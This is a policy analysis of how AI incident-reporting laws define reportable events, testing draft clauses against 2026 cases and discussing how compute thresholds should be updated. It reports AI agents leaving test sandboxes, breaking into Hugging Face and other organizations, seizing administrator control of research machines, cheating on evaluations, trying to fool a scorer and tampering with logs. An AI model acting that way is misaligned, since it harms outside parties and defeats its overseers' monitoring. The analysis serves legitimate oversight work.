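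The boundary still depends on interpretation. In 2022, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and it meets the other conditions. The Act also lets the FDA bring some excluded functions back under regulation if it finds them reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. This power makes a broad exclusion less risky, because the agency can correct a mistake without waiting for Congress.

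### Exclusions for testing

AI laws need a testing exclusion for much the same reason that export rules needed one for vulnerability research. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, runs 5,000 trials a week to see whether a model will interfere with a shutdown command. If the model interferes in 2 percent of them, the team produces 100 cases a week. Without an exclusion, the Kill Switch Act could require 5,200 reports a year about behavior the team provoked on purpose, which the company could avoid by ending the tests. Violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day.

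However, developers are most likely to first see dangerous behavior in tests, and they decide what to call a test. A test can also harm outsiders, as happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

SB 53's exclusion covers only deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it. That limit is sensible because deception that nobody tried to provoke is better evidence of how the model will behave in normal use. The other incident categories have no testing exclusion, but a harmless test cannot trigger them.

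The Kill Switch Act's exclusion is much wider. It covers "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to all four kinds of incident. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. It does not define "other structured testing", so a test that fails the definition of red-teaming may still be excluded. A company could release an unfinished agent to two million customers, compare two versions of it and call the release a structured test. Deleting "or other structured testing" would prevent this, but ordinary tests that are not adversarial would also lose the exclusion.

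The bill's other limit, that a system be offered to third parties, is part of the draft's definition of a covered *entity*, although Broadband Breakfast describes it as a condition on the covered systems. A company qualifies if it operates a covered system, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The definition of covered *technology* depends only on whether the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million.

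The draft can therefore be read in two ways. If a company qualifies because of one product, its duties may extend to all its systems above the cost threshold, including unreleased ones, or they may apply only to that product. On the second reading, a model released in March 2027 could not be covered before January 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026. Neither reading covers a laboratory that uses its models only internally.

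A third-party condition is defensible in rules about shutdown equipment, since the public relies on released products and a laboratory can usually stop its own experiments. It is less defensible in rules about incident reports, because an unreleased model can deceive its developer or enter another company's computers. A drafter could keep the condition for shutdown equipment and drop it for incident reports.

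A testing exclusion that borrows from the export rules could read:

*An event during a test is not a reportable incident if*

- *before the test began, the developer recorded its boundaries and the kind of behavior it was meant to provoke;*
- *the event was behavior of that kind;*
- *the event had no effect on any person, computer system or data outside those boundaries; and*
- *no customer or member of the public was using the system in the test.*

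| Event | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| A model resists shutdown in a sealed test of whether it will do so | Excluded |
| A model deliberately fails a test of its knowledge of biological weapons | Not excluded: the test was not meant to provoke this |
| An agent leaves a red-team exercise and reads a supplier's files | Not excluded: the event affected an outside system |
| An unfinished agent deceives a monitor during a public trial | Not excluded: customers were using it |

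An event outside the exclusion must still meet the definition of an incident before anyone has to report it. The main way to abuse this clause would be to list every imaginable behavior in every test record. A regulator should therefore be able to compare the record with the instructions the testers gave the model, much as export officials can check a claim of vulnerability disclosure. Developers could still include excluded events in their periodic summaries of catastrophic risk.

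## Testing the definitions on real and ordinary cases

A drafter who has written a trigger, a harm threshold and some exclusions has to check how they work together. The easiest way is to decide how the law should treat a set of cases and then apply the text to them, much as programmers write down what a program should produce before they run it.

### The procedure

1. State in one sentence what the duty is for.
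2. List events that the duty should cover and ordinary events that it should not. Write down the answer for each before looking at the text.
3. Apply the text to each case word by word, and record which words decide it.
4. Count the misses (cases the text wrongly leaves out) and the false catches (cases it wrongly includes). Count unclear results separately.
5. Change the text and run every case again, including those it got right before. Then try it on new cases.

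The third step should use only the facts a company would have had while its deadline was running. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It was still unclear then whether the intruder had taken customer or partner data, KQED reported, so a trigger that depended on whether data was taken would have been hard to apply that week. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a similar complaint about the state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. They argue that a company often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk to the public without further investigation, and that the purpose of a report is to start one.

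The drafter should also weight the two counts. With the earlier invented losses of 99 for a missed report and 1 for a needless one, a draft with one miss and 20 false catches has a total loss of 119, while a draft with no misses and 60 false catches has a total loss of 60. The second draft is therefore better, even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes.

Sorting the cases in the second step is a policy choice. If a company's agents break into its own computers and harm nobody else, a drafter who wants the government to learn about injuries will put the event on the "do not report" list, while one who wants early warning will put it on the "report" list. Careful wording cannot settle that disagreement, but the lists make it visible before the drafters debate the wording.

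A small set of cases also proves little. A perfect score on twelve randomly chosen cases cannot rule out an error rate of roughly one in five, because a definition that gave the wrong answer in 22 percent of all possible cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all twelve right (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Real test cases aren't random, since they come from companies that noticed an incident and chose to publish it, or from reporters who found out.

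### Six events from 2026

The lists below assume that the duty is to send a short report and that its purpose is early warning.

**The Hugging Face breach.** In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents built on the models reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. One agent also took control of an application run by a customer of another company, Modal. According to an update to an earlier notice (OpenAI, 2026), the agents also used four people's or organizations' accounts on four other services. OpenAI did not report any injuries.

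**OpenAI's internal server.** From May, agents in training runs for research models exchanged messages with one another and reached the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of those runs. On July 4 their activity knocked out an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's account of this period mentions no damage to outsiders.

OpenAI describes a third event as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, although it began as that intrusion was ending. Between July 13 and July 19, agents gained full administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers that supported its virtual machines. OpenAI was again the only known victim.

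Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a website in Germany, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

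METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked a model to update a web app. As Arnold and Llerena recount, the model instead took a screenshot of a fake version of the app, which harmed nobody.

The first five belong on the list of events to report. The fake app is less clear. The model misled an evaluator, but METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a regulator would learn more from a quarterly count of such episodes than from hundreds of urgent reports. The same reasoning applies to the agent that copied the original software into its answer when OpenAI had told it to recreate it. Another drafter might reasonably disagree, because OpenAI thinks that rewarding this kind of cheating in training may have contributed to the July breach.

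Four of the six events involve OpenAI, probably in part because it gave a detailed account. Meta has disclosed a similar breach. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A legislature with time and staff should test the definitions on those too.

### Six ordinary cases

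None of these should require a report:

- A chatbot gives a lawyer a citation to a court case that does not exist.
- A character in an interactive story claims to be a machine hiding from its makers.
- A model playing poker bets heavily on a weak hand.
- A purchasing bot tells a supplier that it can pay $8,000, although its owner has authorized $10,000.
- A coding agent deletes the wrong one of two files that it is allowed to edit.
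- A trading program buys $5,000 of shares every Monday under a fixed rule.

We assume the first five cases run on a released frontier model. Otherwise the computing threshold would exclude all of them, and we could not test the rest of each definition.

### Results under the three texts

The table applies SB 53, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the July 13 draft of the Kill Switch Act to each case, with the words that decide the result in quotation marks. Arnold and Llerena write that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically to California, so the SB 53 column also shows how those states' laws would treat the cases.

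| Case | Report it? | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Unclear: no "bodily injury", but perhaps deception showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably not covered: "other structured testing" |
| OpenAI's internal server | Yes | Not covered: no "bodily injury", and no clear "deceptive techniques" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Unclear: training may not be "structured testing", but the models were unreleased |
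| OpenAI's research computers | Yes | Not covered: no "bodily injury", and an intrusion is not in itself deception | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably not covered: "other structured testing" |
| Anthropic's three organizations | Yes | Not covered: no "bodily injury" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably not covered: "other structured testing" |
| German website | Yes | Not covered: no "bodily injury" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Unclear: depends on whether the agents were in "structured testing" |
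| Fake app | No | Not covered: METR is not "the frontier developer" | Unclear: "loss of control" might include any disobedience | Not covered: "structured testing" |
| Invented citation | No | Not covered: not "against the frontier developer" | Not covered: same words | Not covered: hides nothing from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism" |
| Story character | No | Not covered: no "deceptive techniques", since the user knows it is fiction | Not covered: same words | Not covered: the model "pursues" no goal of its own |
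| Poker bluff | No | Not covered: not "against the frontier developer" | Not covered: same words | Not covered: an opponent is not a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism" |
| Purchasing bot | No | Not covered: not "against the frontier developer" | Not covered: same words | Not covered: nor is a supplier |
| Wrong file deleted | No | Not covered: no "bodily injury" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably not covered: a mistake is not "a goal" |
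| Scheduled trading program | No | Not covered: not a "frontier model" | Not covered: same words | Not covered: not "artificial intelligence" |

None of the three texts clearly covers any of the five events that should be reported. Of the fifteen results, seven are misses or probable misses and eight are unclear. None of the texts clearly covers any of the seven events that should not be reported, though two of those twenty-one results are unclear. In these cases, at least, the triggers are much more likely to miss something serious than to cover something trivial.

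The ordinary cases are easy to exclude because narrow terms such as "frontier model" and "against the frontier developer" rule them out before anyone has to decide what deception means. Small changes to the facts make them harder. If the coding agent deleted the wrong file at a power company, it would have acted contrary to an instruction "in a context relating to critical infrastructure", which the Kill Switch Act gives as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. The company could still reply that an agent that makes a mistake has no unintended goal. The bill does not make clear whether acting contrary to an instruction in that context counts as having an unintended goal, or whether the goal must be shown separately.

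### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

Three of SB 53's four incident categories do not cover the breach, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July and concluded that the breach might meet some of them, but that it was far less clear whether it met them all. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

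Better evidence came a month later, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. Those techniques are deceptive under almost any definition, and the scoring software belonged to the developer.

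The next element, "to subvert the controls or monitoring", is hard to apply because some agents were trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. They had read a public description of the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's own version did not. The attempt may count if "to subvert" refers to a purpose, but if it refers to a result, there was nothing to subvert, and the regulator would have to rely on the logs instead.

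The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company.

The last element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the most doubtful. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too remote from a catastrophe of the size the statute describes, and pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible damage. But SB 53's list of conduct that can lead to a catastrophe includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the breach arguably involved both. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so either side could win.

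California officials have taken the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have considered the attempts to trick the scorer. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, so under the 15-day deadline a report would have been due on August 4, before the hearing.

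Suppose a small clinic had used one of the affected servers, and a patient had been hurt when it failed. If the agents were out of control, the same behavior would then be reportable under SB 53. The different result would come from bad luck at the clinic, not from anything new about the model.

OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily and has since asked for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. A drafter should check that claim against the text of SB 1047 before borrowing from it.

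### The same breach under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's deception category raises the same doubts as California's. The Act's category for model weights does not require harm, but OpenAI's account does not report that the agents obtained any weights. Whether the Act covers this case therefore depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which is undefined.

The breach counts as a loss of control if the term covers any act outside a model's permission, or if it means leaving a test environment. It probably does not count if a stop command must fail, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 and has not reported that any agent resisted. It does not count if the loss must be lasting, because OpenAI isolated the main model's weights and later deactivated the model.

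After the July 4 outage, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, but by July 8 the agents had regained internet access. For the next eleven days, a restriction that OpenAI believed it had restored was not working. This helps the regulator, because a company that can stop its agents at any moment but doesn't know that it needs to arguably cannot limit them *reliably*. The company would answer that failing to notice the problem counts as poor monitoring rather than loss of control.

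The reading also determines when the deadline starts. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, although the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp what this meant. If leaving the environment is loss of control, the 72 hours could have started then, because under the bill they run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. A report would have been due by June 3 at the latest, more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11. On the narrower readings, the government would have received no report.

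### The same breach under the Kill Switch Act

If the breach had happened outside a test, the Kill Switch Act would probably have covered it on two grounds. The agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism. Their behavior also seems to meet the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI did intend the agents to solve the test, though not by stealing the answers. But it found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group, which is harder to describe as a goal OpenAI intended.

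The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines both a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario as occurring "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude the OpenAI agents' entry into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working through a structured test at the time. A regulator could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, and that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". The second point doesn't help much because the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", and OpenAI's reading seems more likely.

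The bill's requirement that a company offer its technology to third parties is a second obstacle, because the unreleased model did most of the damage. The obstacle is smaller than it first appears, since agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But Sol came out in 2026, so it could not have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year. It would be covered only if the bill lets a company qualify through an older product.

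The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI explained it, so nobody could have tested the wording on this case. But the facts that exposed the problem were public by July 23, when Representative Lieu introduced the bill with the testing exclusion still in it.

### An illustrative redraft

The following drafts replace one trigger in the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control of such model", and leave the bill's other categories unchanged. They illustrate the procedure and are not a finished proposal.

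Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting should cover unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security. Those are good aims but vague triggers. A first draft could look for an event that engineers can find in a log:

*A frontier developer must report an event in which its frontier model, during a test or otherwise, enters a computer system or account belonging to someone else without authorization, or reaches the internet from an environment that the developer had closed to it.*

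This definition covers the breaches at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organizations, the German website and OpenAI's internal server. It excludes all seven cases that should not be reported. But it misses the takeover of OpenAI's research computers, because they did not belong to someone else. This omission is serious because an agent that controls the machines its developer uses to contain it may be able to remove the containment.

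A second draft could add *administrator control, which the developer had not given the model, of a system used to run, contain or monitor the developer's models*. It gets all twelve cases right, which is the moment to distrust it, because the drafter wrote it with those twelve cases in view. Four new ones are more informative:

- A woman gives a shopping agent the password to her account at a store whose terms prohibit bots.
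- A model posts its developer's confidential test results on a public code-sharing site, against instructions but through an account that it is allowed to use.
- An outside institute tests a model on a simulated company, and the model invents false identities to fool the simulated staff.
- A criminal tells a model to break into a hospital's records, and it succeeds.

The shopping agent exposes a fault. The woman authorized the visit but the store did not, so "without authorization" could make every such purchase reportable. A third draft corrects this:

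*A frontier developer must report an event in which its frontier model, during a test or otherwise,*

- *enters a computer system or account belonging to someone else, without permission from the owner or an account holder;*
- *reaches the internet from an environment that the developer had closed to it; or*
- *gains administrator control, which the developer had not given it, of a system used to run, contain or monitor the developer's models.*

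| Case | Report it? | Result under the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Covered: "belonging to someone else" |
| OpenAI's internal server | Yes | Covered: "reaches the internet" |
| OpenAI's research computers | Yes | Covered: "administrator control" |
| Anthropic's three organizations | Yes | Covered: "belonging to someone else" |
| German website | Yes | Covered: "belonging to someone else" |
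| Fake app | No | Not covered: the model entered nothing |
| Invented citation | No | Not covered: same reason |
| Story character | No | Not covered: same reason |
| Poker bluff | No | Not covered: same reason |
| Purchasing bot | No | Not covered: same reason |
| Wrong file deleted | No | Not covered: the agent had access to the file |
| Scheduled trading program | No | Not covered: not a "frontier model" |
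| Shopping agent (new) | No | Not covered: permission from "an account holder" |
| Confidential results posted (new) | Yes | **Missed**: the account was open to the model |
| False identities in a simulation (new) | No | Not covered: no real system |
| Break-in ordered by a criminal (new) | Yes | Covered: "belonging to someone else" |

The draft covers six of the seven events that should be reported and none of the nine that should not. Its main advantage is that a company can apply it within days, because nobody has to decide whether the model was deceptive, what it was trying to achieve, or how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe. It also covers the misconfigured tests at Anthropic, which a rule about escaping from a closed environment might have missed because the environment was never properly closed.

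However, the developer would have to send more reports. Without a harm threshold, the trigger covers even an agent that accidentally enters a stranger's poorly secured folder and leaves at once. It also covers misuse, and break-ins ordered by criminals could outnumber all other reportable events. A drafter could let developers report those in periodic batches and count intrusions with the same cause as one event. Where a rapid report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice, followed by a fuller account once the company has dealt with the incident. The fuller account could include details that SB 53's short form does not cover, such as how the company detected the event, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier signs.

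The one miss in the table may be worth accepting. Adding *or discloses information against instructions* would cover the posted test results, but also every email that an agent sent to the wrong colleague. The drafter could limit the addition to information about the developer's safety tests, but would then have another term to define.

More seriously, the redraft does not cover a model that keeps working after an order to stop, unless the model also enters a closed system. The old wording, "loss of control", plausibly did. The table could not reveal this gap because none of the sixteen cases involves an ignored stop command, so finding it required comparing the new wording with the old. The drafter can fix it by adding a stop-command clause like the one in the earlier definition of loss of control.

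## Keeping the definitions current

A definition that handles every test case correctly when a legislature passes it can be wrong a few years later because the technology has changed. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, commercial machines soon overtook the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls had little effect.

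### Why a computing threshold drifts

How quickly a fixed threshold becomes underinclusive depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3 times across the interval). They studied models from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate is weak evidence about newer training methods.

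If efficiency improves r times a year, the capability of a model trained with 10^26 operations will need only 10^25 after

t = log 10 / log r years

If the computing needed to match a model falls threefold each year, t is 2.1 years, or about 25 months. If it falls sixfold, t is 1.3 years, or about 15 months. Counting from September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a developer could match a 2025 model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing by about October 2027 at the slower rate, or by about January 2027 at the faster rate. The calculation assumes that every ability improves at the same rate, which is unlikely.

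Cheaper computing has the opposite effect. More companies, including companies well behind the leaders, can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but what such a model can do stays the same. This is one reason Epoch AI expects more than 200 such models by 2030.

Developers are also shifting computing from training to use. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, rather than 500, each answer takes about 10^16 operations instead of 10^14. The answers may be much better, but none of the added computing counts toward the threshold.

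Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on the law's purpose. Legislators who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability will need to lower it as algorithms improve, while those who want to cover only the few most advanced models will need to raise it. A drafter should settle the purpose before giving anyone the power to change the threshold.

### Ways to update a definition

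| Method | Speed | Legal strength | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Months to years, with no deadline | Binding; can change any definition | Either house of the legislature, or the president or governor by veto |
| US federal agency rule | Several months to several years | Binding within the power the statute grants | White House reviewers, courts, or Congress by passing a resolution that the president signs |
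| EU delegated act | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections | Binding; can change the thresholds in the AI Act | European Parliament or Council; the EU courts can annul it |
| Annual recommendations | Once a year | None until the legislature acts | The legislature, by doing nothing |
| Non-binding guidance | Weeks to months | Persuasive only | Usually nobody, but courts can disregard it |
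| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Ends the definition or duty automatically | Anyone who can block a renewal |

Much of the delay in issuing a federal rule comes from the required procedure. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the procedure by statute.

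Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act provides a quicker route to a binding change by letting the European Commission amend the thresholds for systemic risk and supplement the benchmarks and indicators. Maldonado notes that the article expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds. Under Article 97, an amendment takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The underlying definition of high-impact capabilities changes without amendment because it refers to the most advanced models.

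Guidance is faster still, but it can't change a number in a statute. It works best where the text leaves room for interpretation, and a company that relies on it risks a court disagreeing.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a definition, but if they cannot agree on a replacement, the duties that depend on it may lapse. SB 1047 avoided this problem. Its first computing thresholds were to apply until January 1, 2027, when figures set by California's Government Operations Agency would replace them. If the agency missed the date, the old figures would stay in force until it acted. A drafter who wants an expiry date should copy that default.

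### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 uses the weakest method that involves a fixed schedule. Under the review clause in AGORA's copy of the law, the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, any changes that three of the law's definitions need: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature does not have to follow the recommendations.

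Earlier drafts of the bill had stronger provisions for updating its definitions. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, changes to the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, went further and would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a new board's approval. Newsom said in his veto message that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", yet the law he signed a year later has a slower updating mechanism. The law firm Orrick warns in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that nothing guarantees the law's thresholds will keep pace.

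Two of the criteria the department must consider, early determination and simplicity, favor keeping a computing threshold rather than replacing it with a capability test. None of the criteria mentions dangerous capability. The department could address it under the clause's general instruction to reflect technological developments, but a cautious department might recommend a threshold that is easy to apply but increasingly misses dangerous models.

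The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If a federal official raised a national threshold to 10^27 operations, the department would have a reason to recommend the same figure for California, even if the state had learned of dangerous models below that threshold.

The first report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The California Department of Technology's entry in the state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and no later filing has been found. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department stopped taking public comments on June 1, so those comments predate the Hugging Face breach.

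They would have been of limited use for the breach anyway, because the review clause leaves out "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". The Governor of California's signing announcement (2025) described yearly recommendations for updates "to the law", which is broader than the clause. Incident definitions also become outdated, usually because models do something the drafters did not list rather than because a number is too high.

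California is now revising its incident definition separately. In September 2026, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The order called for an updated definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The Government Operations Agency delivered its report two months later. The report recommends that disclosure rules cover loss-of-control scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Its proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

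The review was quick, but the legislature still has to pass a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, although a two-thirds vote in each house can make a bill effective immediately. The episode is a poor model for routine updating because the process started only after a widely reported attack.

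Adding the incident definition to the yearly review would be a small change, but the reviewers would also need the right evidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Reviewers can use this summary to identify needless reports more easily than missing ones, because developers have no duty to report events outside the definition. A statute could require developers to list the serious events they decided not to report, with their reasons, and let the reviewers examine the list.

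### The FRONTIER Act's one-way adjustment

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted". An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

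There are good reasons to limit the power in this way. Lowering a threshold imposes duties, audits and penalties on companies Congress chose to leave out, and many people would prefer that elected legislators decide this. A startup can plan and raise money knowing that only a new statute can lower the threshold to its level. Raising the financial figures also makes sense as prices rise, and a higher computing threshold would keep a small federal office from supervising hundreds of ordinary models.

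The bill gives the Under Secretary a goal that this power cannot achieve. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that the law covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model will need less computing, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. The Under Secretary could find that models trained with 10^25 operations now present catastrophic risk and publish that finding, but could not lower the threshold to cover them.

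The Under Secretary also cannot use this power to reverse a mistaken increase. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 then helped someone attack a power grid, Congress would have to pass a law to restore the original figure.

Allowing the threshold to be lowered would not be enough if the process remained slow. Suppose a review starts two years after enactment, the rulemaking takes a year, and the new threshold takes effect six months later. If the computing needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would by then take only about 2 × 10^24. The Under Secretary may start a review earlier, and would need to do so to keep the threshold current.

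On balance, a limited power to both raise and lower the threshold is better. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower it no further than a stated minimum, and only after publishing evidence of a particular dangerous capability and giving the same 180 days' notice. Startups would still know the lowest threshold that could apply to them without a new statute.

### Limits on federal agencies

Before *Loper Bright*, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Without that doctrine, Congress takes a greater risk when it leaves a vague definition for an agency to complete.

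*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor" but did not expressly let it define the term further. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the department's reading because it found the statute ambiguous and the reading reasonable. Today the court would probably decide for itself which reading fits the statute better.

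An agency's rule on the meaning of "loss of control" could face the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act expressly directs the Under Secretary to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. A company could argue that Congress would have included a similar instruction for loss of control if it had wanted the agency to define that term. *Loper Bright* leaves express delegations largely intact, so adding a sentence that delegates the definition would remove most of that risk.

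The **major questions doctrine** is a separate limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency may claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Suppose Congress lets an agency define the "technical conditions" for a frontier model, and the agency uses a computing threshold for ten years. Developers then find a way to train highly capable models with little computing, and the agency adds a capability test to cover them. A skeptical court might hold that the general phrase "technical conditions" did not clearly authorize such a large expansion.

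A third limit, the nondelegation doctrine, is less of an obstacle. It requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept that lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). None of these federal doctrines restricts California's agencies, so they do not explain why the state removed its Attorney General's power.

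For a federal drafter, the implication is that the statute should settle the policy and name each power it delegates, while the agency sets the figures and test methods. For example:

*The Under Secretary may by regulation*

- *raise or lower the computing threshold, but not below 10^24 or above 10^27 operations;*
- *extend the definition of a frontier model to models below the threshold that can materially help a person make a weapon capable of mass casualties, carry out a major cyberattack without supervision, or evade their developer's control; and*
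- *specify which events count as loss of control.*

At a rate of 3 times a year, the lower limit would be adequate for about four years, after which Congress would have to revisit it. The clause makes clear that the agency may use a capability test, even if it doesn't at first. The clause's main risk is that an administration opposed to regulation could raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt many models at once, so the statute should require published evidence for changes in either direction.

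### A capability definition kept by a technical body

Maldonado goes further, proposing that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep a capability-based definition current in consultation with industry. This would directly address the drift in computing thresholds.

A capability definition makes it harder for a company to predict whether its model will count as a frontier model. Suppose a company starts a training run in March that will use 6 × 10^25 operations. Under a 10^26 threshold, it knows before it starts that the original run alone will not make the model a frontier model. If the law uses a capability definition instead, the company finds out only when it tests the finished model in August, and the center may have changed the test in June. The company could then need a safety framework and an auditor just as it was about to release the product.

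A statute can reduce these drawbacks and keep the capability test. It could apply the edition of the test in force when training began, unless the center found an urgent danger. It could also give newly covered developers 90 days to meet duties that take preparation. Incident reporting should start at once, because a dangerous model can cause an incident on its first day.

The law could also keep a computing threshold to determine who must run the test. Every model above 10^26 operations would remain covered. Developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to test them, and a model in that range would be covered only if it showed one of the listed capabilities. The company in the example would then know in March that it had to budget for testing, but not whether its model would be covered. A distilled model could still fall below 10^25, so the testing duty should also apply to any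 model trained mainly on a frontier model's outputs.
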